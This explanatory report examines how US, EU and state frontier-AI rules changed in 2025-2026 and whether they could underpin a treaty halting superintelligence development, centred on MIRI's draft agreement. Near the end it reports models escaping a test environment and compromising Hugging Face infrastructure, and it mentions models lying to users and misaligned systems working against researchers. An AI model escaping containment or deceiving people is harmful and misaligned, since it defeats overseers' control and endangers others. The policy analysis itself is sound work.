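# The rollback of frontier AI rules in 2025 and 2026, and whether existing law can support a halt to superintelligence

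## What a halt would need from the law, and which rules existed in January 2025

Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build it, and some researchers think it could cause human extinction. Many of those researchers want governments to stop the work until someone knows how to do it safely. Here, a "halt" means an enforced stop to developing superintelligence. Its advocates usually propose an international agreement that each country carries out through its own laws.

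By January 2025 the United States, the European Union and a few US states had made or drafted rules for the most capable AI models. These included reporting duties, export licences for chips, and thresholds of computing power above which extra obligations apply. Some plans for a halt treat these rules as building blocks, meaning existing legal duties, powers or institutions that a halt could reuse. Over the following two years governments revoked, delayed or weakened several of the rules, and in 2026 they brought some controls back. How much these changes matter for a halt depends on what a halt requires and how much of that the rules originally provided.

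### What a halt asks of national law

The most detailed draft agreement for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen treaty articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet, and sketch a staged path towards it. The draft gives numbers, which makes it useful for comparison.

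Most of the draft's numbers are in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP starts, the government must report it to an international technical body, with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban applies above 10^23 FLOP. The weights of many such models (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already public, so nobody can stop people using them, but governments could still stop large modifications.

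The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger group, list it by location and serial number, and move it if necessary.

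The chip limit reinforces the training limit because somebody who hides a cluster just under the chip limit can do a little unmonitored training but would need a very long time for anything bigger. At its theoretical top speed, an H100 performs 9.9 x 10^14 operations per second, so 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

To keep such a promise at home, a government would have to know where the chips are and who plans to train large models, before the training starts. Some official would need the power to license or forbid a training run. If a forbidden model were built anyway, somebody would need the power to stop its release, since weights can't be recalled once they reach the public internet. Enforcing these rules would require penalties heavy enough to deter rich companies, and a body with the staff and authority to impose them. The draft's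 Article IX obliges each country to create or empower such an agency for research, and to amend its statutes where the penalties require it.

Scher and colleagues would forbid research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, which is the most unusual item on the list. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a fixed FLOP limit would allow more and more capable models, and home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues describe the research ban as regrettable and necessary.

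### The rules in force or due

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). The reports were to cover current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, which deliberately try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster was to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set other conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second.

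The duty to report planned training runs was the most relevant one in American law, because a halt authority would want to know about those runs. But the rule establishing it was never finalized. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts that Commerce proposed the rule in September 2024. Commerce also never finalized a second proposed rule, which would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on American hardware.

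The order's legal basis was also an awkward one for a ban, because it was a power to keep things in supply. The order required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for securing what national defence needs, and gave its purpose as ensuring the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that earlier chip controls, which began in October 2022, had aimed mainly at China, Hong Kong and Macau, while the new rule required a licence for chip exports worldwide. Close allies got an exception. Most other countries got a quota, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025)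 put at roughly 50,000 H100 chips each for 2025 to 2027. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) if training had taken 10^26 operations or more.

Export controls are attractive for a halt because they come with a licensing office, sales records, and knowledge of where exported chips end up. But export law does not cover chips that an American company buys and runs in America, where much of the training happens. The rule also did not try to reduce training overall. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the aim as keeping the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. American companies that wanted a single authorisation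 to build data centres around the world had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States.

The quotas were also very large relative to the limits in the MIRI draft. Running at theoretical full speed, 50,000 H100s would reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*). Its duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider may contest the presumption for its model.

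The Act contained the closest thing in these rules to a power to stop a release. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that plans to sell a model may have to notify the Commission before training ends, because the two-week deadline starts when the company knows the model will cross the threshold. The Act is much harder to apply to a company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house for its own research, which is one of the cases a halt would most need to cover.

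No US state had a frontier safety law in January 2025. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, due to take effect in 2026, but it dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. California had passed a law on disclosing training data. California's SB 1047 came closest to a frontier safety law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and required developers to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a successor, SB 53, in January 2025, and New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March.

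| What a halt needs | Nearest rule in January 2025 | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Know who trains large models | Executive Order 14110 reports; EU notification | US rule not final; EU duty not yet due |
| Know where the chips are | Executive Order 14110 cluster reports; Diffusion Rule licences | Only giant clusters, or chips sold abroad |
| License or forbid a training run | None | |
| Stop a release | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Not enforceable until August 2026 |
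| Penalties | EU fines; US export-control penalties | None for training as such |
| An enforcement body | EU AI Office; Bureau of Industry and Security | Neither can forbid a run |
| Restrict research | None in AI law | |

The empty row in the middle matters most. In January 2025, a company in the United States or the EU could begin a training run of any size without anyone's permission. Governments had given themselves powers to learn about large models, slow their spread abroad and, in Europe, pull them from sale, but not to prevent a company from making one.

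The United States also had no obvious body to hold such a power. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, had the right expertise, but it depended on companies' cooperation and could not order them to do anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the Commerce Department had set up the institute under longstanding authorities, and that lawmakers of both parties had sponsored bills to establish it in statute.

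Laws not specific to AI may also be relevant. For the research ban, Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment it was created, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. Export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. For moving privately owned chips, they suggest the government's power to take property with compensation. None of these powers was designed for software research, and whether the 1946 rule is constitutional is unsettled even for nuclear secrets. As precedents for countries binding their own industries to a treaty, Scher and colleagues cite two cases in which Congress passed new legislation, the 1998 statute that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Clean Air Act amendments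 that followed the ozone treaty.

### One training run under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 x 10^24 FLOP, about the figure Scher and colleagues cite for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. One H100 would need about 58,000 days to do this at its theoretical full speed. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would need about a month at that speed, but more likely two or three, because real training runs achieve only part of it.

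Under the draft agreement, the run would be illegal because it is five times over the limit and uses a cluster 125 times larger than anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. Article II would also have governments assume that an unauthorised run of this size is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says.

The same run is half the size at which the EU Act presumes systemic risk. The provider would have to produce only the ordinary paperwork for general-purpose models, some of which the Act waives for open models. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, but it would have to justify that for the individual model.

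The US rules would not cover this run. Its compute is a twentieth of the 10^26 reporting threshold. Its cluster of 2,000 H100s is also below the reporting threshold for clusters, which is 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would not control the weights, because they are below the 10^26 threshold and, in the case of gpt-oss-120B, open. The rule exempted open weights of any size, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

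| Training FLOP | Draft agreement | Rules of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | No special duty |
| Above 10^23 | Ban on further training of older models | US reports, for biological models only |
| Above 10^24 | Ban on all training | No further duty |
| Above 10^25 | Ban | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| Above 10^26 | Ban | US reports; US export licence for closed weights |

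Officials could change the thresholds in existing rules, but turning a duty to report into a ban would almost certainly take a legislature. Under Article 51, the Commission amends the EU threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the executive order let the Secretary of Commerce redefine which models and clusters were covered. If Commerce had lowered 10^26 to 10^24, the developer in the example would have had to send the government a report, but could have kept training while writing it.

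The two kinds of threshold also serve opposite purposes. The EU and US thresholds are high so that they cover only the few largest developers. The draft's threshold is deliberately below the frontier to leave a margin for error. MIRI estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. A halt would therefore require regulating companies and universities that the existing rules deliberately left out.

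The gap widens over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that required 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 would require only 10^25 by early 2027 and 10^24 by early 2029. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching the US threshold. The draft would let the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately, for thirty days, before the United States and China had to agree. None of the rules that existed in January 2025 could be relied on to change that quickly.

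### Who can undo each kind of rule

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. The laws supporting it would have to survive many elections, and some kinds of law are much more likely to do so than others.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue or revoke one with a signature, without a vote, consultation or stated reasons. Presidents also freely amend each other's orders. The Federal Register text shows that the cloud-reporting section of the 2023 order builds on an emergency order that President Obama issued in 2015 and President Trump amended in January 2021. An order can only tell agencies to use powers that Congress has already granted, so it cannot create new powers over private companies. Work that agencies have finished can remain in effect after the order is revoked, but unfinished work is at risk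 of being dropped.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency makes under a power from Congress. Normally the agency must publish a proposal, take comments from the public and explain its final choice, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is poor. Repeal goes through the same steps, which often takes a year or more. There are several shortcuts:

- A proposed rule binds nobody, and an agency can simply never finish it.
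- A new president customarily freezes proposals and rules that have not yet taken effect, pending review.
- Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority in both houses, if the president signs.
- An agency can announce non-enforcement, meaning that it will not apply a rule that formally remains in force. Courts rarely compel it to.

Export controls are easier still to change, because Congress exempted them from most of the usual procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore remove them as quickly as it imposes them. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licensing system. It took effect on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule, so the bureau asked for comments at the same time as it made the rule. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

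A federal statute is much harder to undo. Both the House and the Senate must pass a repeal, and the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. The president must then sign the repeal, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. Courts can also strike a statute down as unconstitutional. Even while a statute stands, a president can appoint officials who have no interest in enforcing it, and Congress can withhold the money to enforce it. Some statutes, such as the Defense Production Act, expire unless Congress keeps renewing them. In January 2025 Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, so every American rule described above came from the executive branch or a state.

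An EU regulation binds companies in every member state directly, without national legislation. The Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must both agree. Amending it takes another regulation passed by the same procedure, such as the AI Omnibus of July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Act lets the Commission change some details on its own, including the 10^25 threshold, through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. No single politician can revoke an EU regulation, but only the Commission can formally propose changing one, so its priorities matter a great deal.

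A US state's legislature and governor can amend or repeal a state law through the same process they used to enact it. Federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a subject. Even where Congress has not expressly preempted a state law, courts can find it preempted if a company could not obey both it and federal law, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. A federal agency's rule can preempt state law too, if Congress gave the agency enough authority. A president's order alone cannot preempt state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, or direct agencies to attach conditions to federal grants where Congress has left them the discretion.

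## The case for treating existing law as the first stage of a halt

In January 2025, no American or European AI rule let a government forbid a training run. Some people who want a halt would still build on those rules, because they expect the missing powers to be easier to add to a working system than to create from nothing. Their case is spread over several works, including MIRI's draft agreement, which sketches a path from the present to a treaty. But the fullest arguments for giving governments information and powers early come from two lawyers who oppose a halt.

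In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) ask governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. They think AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody can predict what such systems will do, and that governments need years to build the institutions to deal with them. They therefore want governments to collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard their model weights, all while placing little burden on the industry.

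They call a treaty against frontier AI development a bad idea with no realistic chance of becoming law soon, but they tell readers who disagree to support their measures anyway while campaigning for more. Bullock (2026) repeats the point in a shorter essay and calls powers to gather information "foundational building blocks" for later governance.

A supporter of a halt can accept most of this reasoning and reject the conclusion. However, Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. They think the US government was already abusing such powers in its 2026 contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Their programme would give a halt authority its staff and information, but others would have to argue for giving it the power to stop a company.

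### Why start before the political will exists

An agency can't recruit and train its experts in the month it needs them. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to find scarce specialists, set up secure ways to test models and share results, and design powers that are both flexible and lawful. Federal hiring figures support this. According to LawAI, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year. Even a weak reporting duty would give such people something to practise on, and the burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The need for staff is also a weakness of laws that nobody is paid to enforce. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, J.B. Branch of the consumer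 group Public Citizen said the bill's measures would be "just words on paper" without federal workers.

Supporters also expect to tighten the rules later. Once a law establishes which companies it covers and whom they report to, officials can lower a threshold or widen a definition without designing a new system. This depends on who has the authority to make those changes. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning model. California would have needed a new bill to update the threshold, so Winter and Bullock want agencies to write and update such definitions.

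The successor law, SB 53, has a similar weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability" because it acknowledges that it may become out of date but responds by having an agency write an annual report. Legislators in other states have passed stronger laws. The California State Senate describes New York's RAISE Act as building on SB 53, and Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring outside safety auditors. Arms control has also developed in stages. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions, which were hard to detect, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap those at 150 kilotons.

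Reports could also supply the evidence for deciding on a halt, since companies learn what their models can do before anyone else does. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a member of the group's governance team welcomes a Senate bill because it would build understanding now that allows action later. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy essentially everything about an advanced model, including its weights and training data, before deploying it. The department would assess whether such systems could become superintelligent and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

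It is only a bill, and Winter and Bullock say Washington has treated it as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. It also has a gap, according to the post, because disclosure before deployment comes too late if a model is already dangerous in training or when its developer first uses it in-house. The 2023 executive order was better in this respect because it covered planned training. Even with early reports, officials might not see a clear moment to stop, since Scher and colleagues themselves say that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

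Another argument is that a legal duty gives some people a reason to defend it. Companies hire compliance staff, auditors gain clients, and the politicians who wrote the law want it to work. Some evidence supports this. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have signed a joint letter asking the leading AI companies for a safety agreement that third parties would verify. Winter and Bullock note that the companies affected by Commerce's proposed reporting rule asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law that, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises it, would adopt the main duties of the three state laws and then stop states from making their own.

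OpenAI was defending duties it can accept, and asking for a limit on future ones in return. A company that makes its money from better models has reason to prefer one familiar set of reporting rules to several, but that doesn't give it a reason to defend a ban on training those models. So this argument is much stronger for reporting duties than for the powers a halt would eventually need.

Finally, a government that already has domestic powers can carry out a treaty sooner. MIRI's draft shows how little time there might be.

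### From the present to a treaty in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues list their immediate steps in Appendix B. They want governments to start tracking AI chips and data centres, study smuggling routes, and develop chips that can report their location and the type of work they are doing. They suggest having cloud companies monitor how customers use computing power, a practice that Commerce's unfinished rule on foreign cloud customers would have begun. They also propose hotlines between Washington and Beijing, more money for testing and verification, a government team to assess models, and confidential briefings from AI companies to officials.

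Existing law plays a small part in this list. The appendix calls for export controls flexible enough to keep up with the technology, but otherwise names no statute. The same is true of Appendix C, a six-stage scenario that Scher and colleagues label hypothetical, not a recommendation.

In stage one, the United States and China issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also start tracking chips and research, and declare a limited part of what they find. American officials could draw on the sales and licence records that export controls produce.

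Stage two adds annual confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of data centres. Each government also notifies the other before training runs above an agreed size. The US government cannot give notice of a run it doesn't know about, so it would need a domestic reporting duty like the one in the 2023 order.

In stage three, the two countries negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are used. Stage four is the full agreement, which would almost certainly require new legislation in the United States. In stage five, the world works on making superintelligence safe, which could take decades, and in stage six, the world builds it.

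Appendix D gives the strongest reason to have domestic powers in place before stage four. It sets deadlines for bringing chip clusters under monitoring once the agreement takes effect:

| Cluster size (H100 chips) | Time needed to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
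| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, inspectors would arrive just before the owner could finish a forbidden run. The appendix allows more time for the smallest clusters than the 120 days that the draft's Article V sets for the whole job. To meet this schedule, Scher and colleagues want national authorities to monitor the location of every cluster above 1,000 H100s before the agreement begins. The 2023 order would have required reports only on clusters about a hundred times larger.

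Domestic reporting law is most useful for finding smaller data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, because of their size and power use. Finding smaller ones depends on sales records, mandatory reporting and inspections, which require domestic legal powers. A country without those powers would have to pass a law, hire inspectors and compile a register while the deadlines were already running.

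### Older laws that could restrict research

The draft's ban on some AI research has the least support in current AI law. In their notes on precedent, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might enforce it through four older bodies of law.

The "deemed export" rule covers showing controlled technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. If the government put the relevant methods on the control list, the rule could affect AI laboratories with foreign staff without a new statute. It would not stop a team of American citizens from working together.

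The International Traffic in Arms Regulations are State Department rules on exporting military technology. Until 1996 the government classed encryption as a "defense article" under these rules and used them to hold back private companies' development and use of it. This is the closest precedent for AI research because encryption, like AI, consists of mathematics and software that civilians want to use.

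Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act apply to new patent applications with national security implications, and agencies have issued hundreds for cryptography. But AI companies could avoid the Act by keeping their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

The Atomic Energy Act reaches furthest, since its automatic secrecy applies even to a private researcher's discoveries. The National Nuclear Security Administration decides day to day what the secrecy covers, and Scher and colleagues want their treaty's technical body to do the same for AI research. In 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. The case might have let the Supreme Court settle whether the Act violates free speech, but the government dropped it.

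The United States has already used these laws to restrict civilian research for decades at a time. But the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to write an equivalent for AI. Scher and colleagues propose starting more gently, with controls on research funding and publication. They reason that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and estimate that only about 5,000 work at top AI companies.

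### What other plans for a halt use

Most other halt plans rely less on existing law than MIRI's draft does. MIRI's own research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, comes closest. It favours building the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, which it calls an "Off Switch", and then using them for a halt. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes easier laws that could serve as "stepping stones" from harder ones that address the core problem, but the site's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* adds that the book's authors have much more to say about the harder kind.

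Campaigners have mostly asked for new law. The advocacy group ControlAI, in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In the United States, the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. The act borrows from existing law mainly for its penalties of up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international summit to produce a treaty.

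### How long the rules would have to last

Building on existing law makes sense only if enough of it survives until governments want a halt. How much must survive depends on the reason for building on it. Trained staff may stay in government for a while after a president revokes the rule they worked on. But officials can tighten a threshold only if the law containing it still exists, and a power to inspect data centres speeds up a treaty only if it is in force when the treaty begins.

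If a rule had a one in ten chance of being rolled back each year, it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years, a 35% chance of lasting ten and a 4% chance of lasting thirty. Those odds might be tolerable for a few years of preparation, but they are far too low for a halt that has to last decades. Supporters must therefore assume that governments will replace these rules with more durable ones before or during the halt.

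Winter and Bullock say that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. They mean this as a warning against regulating too early, but it gives advocates of a halt one reason for optimism. They also note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The same inertia would protect a federal statute on frontier AI, if there were one. It does not protect an executive order, and a treaty can also fail. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no end date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

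Supporters could also rely on the weaker assumption that a government can restore a rule faster than it first wrote it, because the drafts and some experienced people remain. Under that assumption, how quickly controls returned in 2026 matters as much to their case as the removals of 2025.

### Whether a small step uses up political will

A modest AI law could make a halt harder. Legislators have little time, and after passing a transparency law they can tell voters they have dealt with AI. Companies can point to their compliance as a reason to do nothing more.

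Scher and colleagues expect political will to grow as leaders come to understand the danger, with stricter measures following at each stage. The will for a full agreement does not exist today, so passing a small law does not use it up. MIRI's post on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill adds that imposing even small burdens on AI development sets a precedent for larger ones.

The state laws are consistent with this reply so far, since California's law did not stop New York or Illinois from adding requirements of their own. But those requirements cover disclosure and auditing, and none of the three laws limits training. They are evidence that one small step can lead to another, but these steps are still far from a halt.

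The objection is strongest when the small step comes with a ban on larger ones. OpenAI's proposal would create modest federal duties and take away the states' power to add more, and Winter and Bullock think Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad preemption law. People who favour small steps can still oppose those that block larger ones, as LawAI did with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives. LawAI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with somewhat stronger federal powers and narrower preemption would be "an excellent first step".

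## The case that existing law cannot carry a halt

Many people who want a halt think the current rules are the wrong place to start. They argue that a halt may have to last for decades, and that a rule the next president can cancel probably won't last that long. They also object that frontier laws require developers to publish, report and assess, and a company can do all of that while it builds superintelligence.

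These two objections have different remedies. Congress could put a reporting duty into a permanent statute, and companies would still be free to train whatever they like. A licence requirement for chip exports can block a shipment, but the office that imposed the requirement can drop it just as quickly.

| What the rule does | A president or agency can undo it | Undoing it takes a legislature |
|---|---|---|
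| Gives officials or the public information | Executive Order 14110 reports | California's SB 53; EU notification duty |
| Can block an export or a release | Chip export licences | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
| Forbids a training run | None | None |

A halt needs a rule in the bottom right corner, and neither the United States nor the EU has one.

### Rules that one election can end

The durability objection here is reconstructed from the reasons Scher and colleagues give for a long halt. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to get an AI system to reliably pursue the goals people intend. Governments should therefore prepare for a long halt, since they can end it early if alignment turns out to be easier than they feared. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, Scher and colleagues think leaders would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse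 and the concentration of power.

A gap in a halt could also undo most of its value. A ban that held under nine presidents out of ten would still leave four years for somebody to build the system it was meant to prevent, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at its theoretical top speed performs 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Supporters of building on existing law can reasonably hope to restore a lost reporting duty, but restoring a lost ban might not help much. Scher and colleagues say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as what they train, which is far more invasive.

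Even if a law stays in place, some of what it requires can disappear. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety commitments, but Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy.

Scher and colleagues accept, however, that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, so a rule that lasts one or two presidential terms would have some value even on their view. The objection also applies more to executive orders and agency rules than to existing law in general. It would apply to a new statute banning superintelligence too, since a later Congress could repeal the ban.

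### Rules that a company can obey while building superintelligence

*Simple summary of AI safety laws* (2026), a briefing for British politicians by the campaign group PauseAI UK, reduces the frontier AI laws of the EU, California and New York to two basic requirements. Companies must follow their own safety protocols, and they must report on those protocols, their models and serious incidents. Companies write the protocols and run the tests themselves. No official body both tests models before release and has the power to stop them, and the American laws provide no way to halt a model already causing harm. New York's legislature did pass a version of the RAISE Act that let the attorney general seek a court order against a release posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but PauseAI UK expected later amendments to remove or reduce that power.

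SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the protocols. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company could in effect write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. However long the law stayed in force, a developer could publish such a document every year and still train superintelligence. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) contrasts this approach with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and verification, and concludes that the California law is not enough.

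Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, makes the point more crudely in Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), calling cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck". This is doubtful as a count of rules, but the comparison is stronger on the power to shut something down, because a health inspector can close a food truck and, on this view, no official has similar authority to halt AI development.

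People who accept this criticism can still support keeping the laws. PauseAI UK recommends that Britain first adopt similar ones, then improve on them by giving its AI Security Institute the power to delay or block a release. Reports can also matter when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident, while recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Still, officials learned of the escape after it happened, and a power to block releases would not have prevented it, because the company was testing the models internally.

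### Why MIRI rejects licensed development

Scher and colleagues reject the alternative of adding the missing power through licensing. Under this approach, a government would require a licence for every large training run and refuse licences for dangerous ones, which would let useful development continue.

Their main reason is that the licensing office would have no reliable test to apply. They write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Developers can't yet stop current models from lying to users or from being talked into forbidden answers. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems once models are so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. The office also couldn't wait for signs of danger before refusing licences, since nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce the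 danger.

A defender of licensing might reply that careful development would solve the problem, because AI systems could do the alignment research. This is a major focus at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while systems strong enough to have a better chance are more dangerous to build. Early systems might also be misaligned, and people would then have to extract useful research from a system working against them. Scher and colleagues allow that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

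Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. They point out that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calls the current path of light regulation "extremely unsafe". It finds no credible account of how this path could stay stable, since governments will want more control as AI becomes militarily important. In a 2026 summary of the agenda, MIRI compares four paths and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one it favours, an "Off Switch" probably followed by a long halt.

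Scher and colleagues don't object to licensing in principle, and their own draft would license some training runs below its ban threshold. For those runs, they rely more on small size and a list of approved methods than on an official's judgement of the finished model. They suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a research field with years of success on alignment problems and a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. Regulated development would then follow, once researchers have a test they trust. Anyone who thinks such a test already exists, or that developers can work one out as they go, has much less reason to prefer a halt to licensing.

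### Whether weak laws do harm

Some critics go further and say a weak law can be worse than useless. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns of a federal law, written to suit the industry, that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. It calls weak regulation that legitimises business as usual "as harmful as no regulation itself". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar complaint about the Great American AI Act. He told Roll Call for *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. A halt would suffer from the same effect, though neither critic was arguing for one.

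A related worry is that officials may cite existing rules as proof that the danger is under control. When more than 100 British lawmakers backed a call for rules on the most powerful AI, a government spokesperson answered that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Britain had no frontier AI law. The example illustrates the worry, but it also weakens the case against weak frontier laws, because officials can evidently give this reassurance without one.

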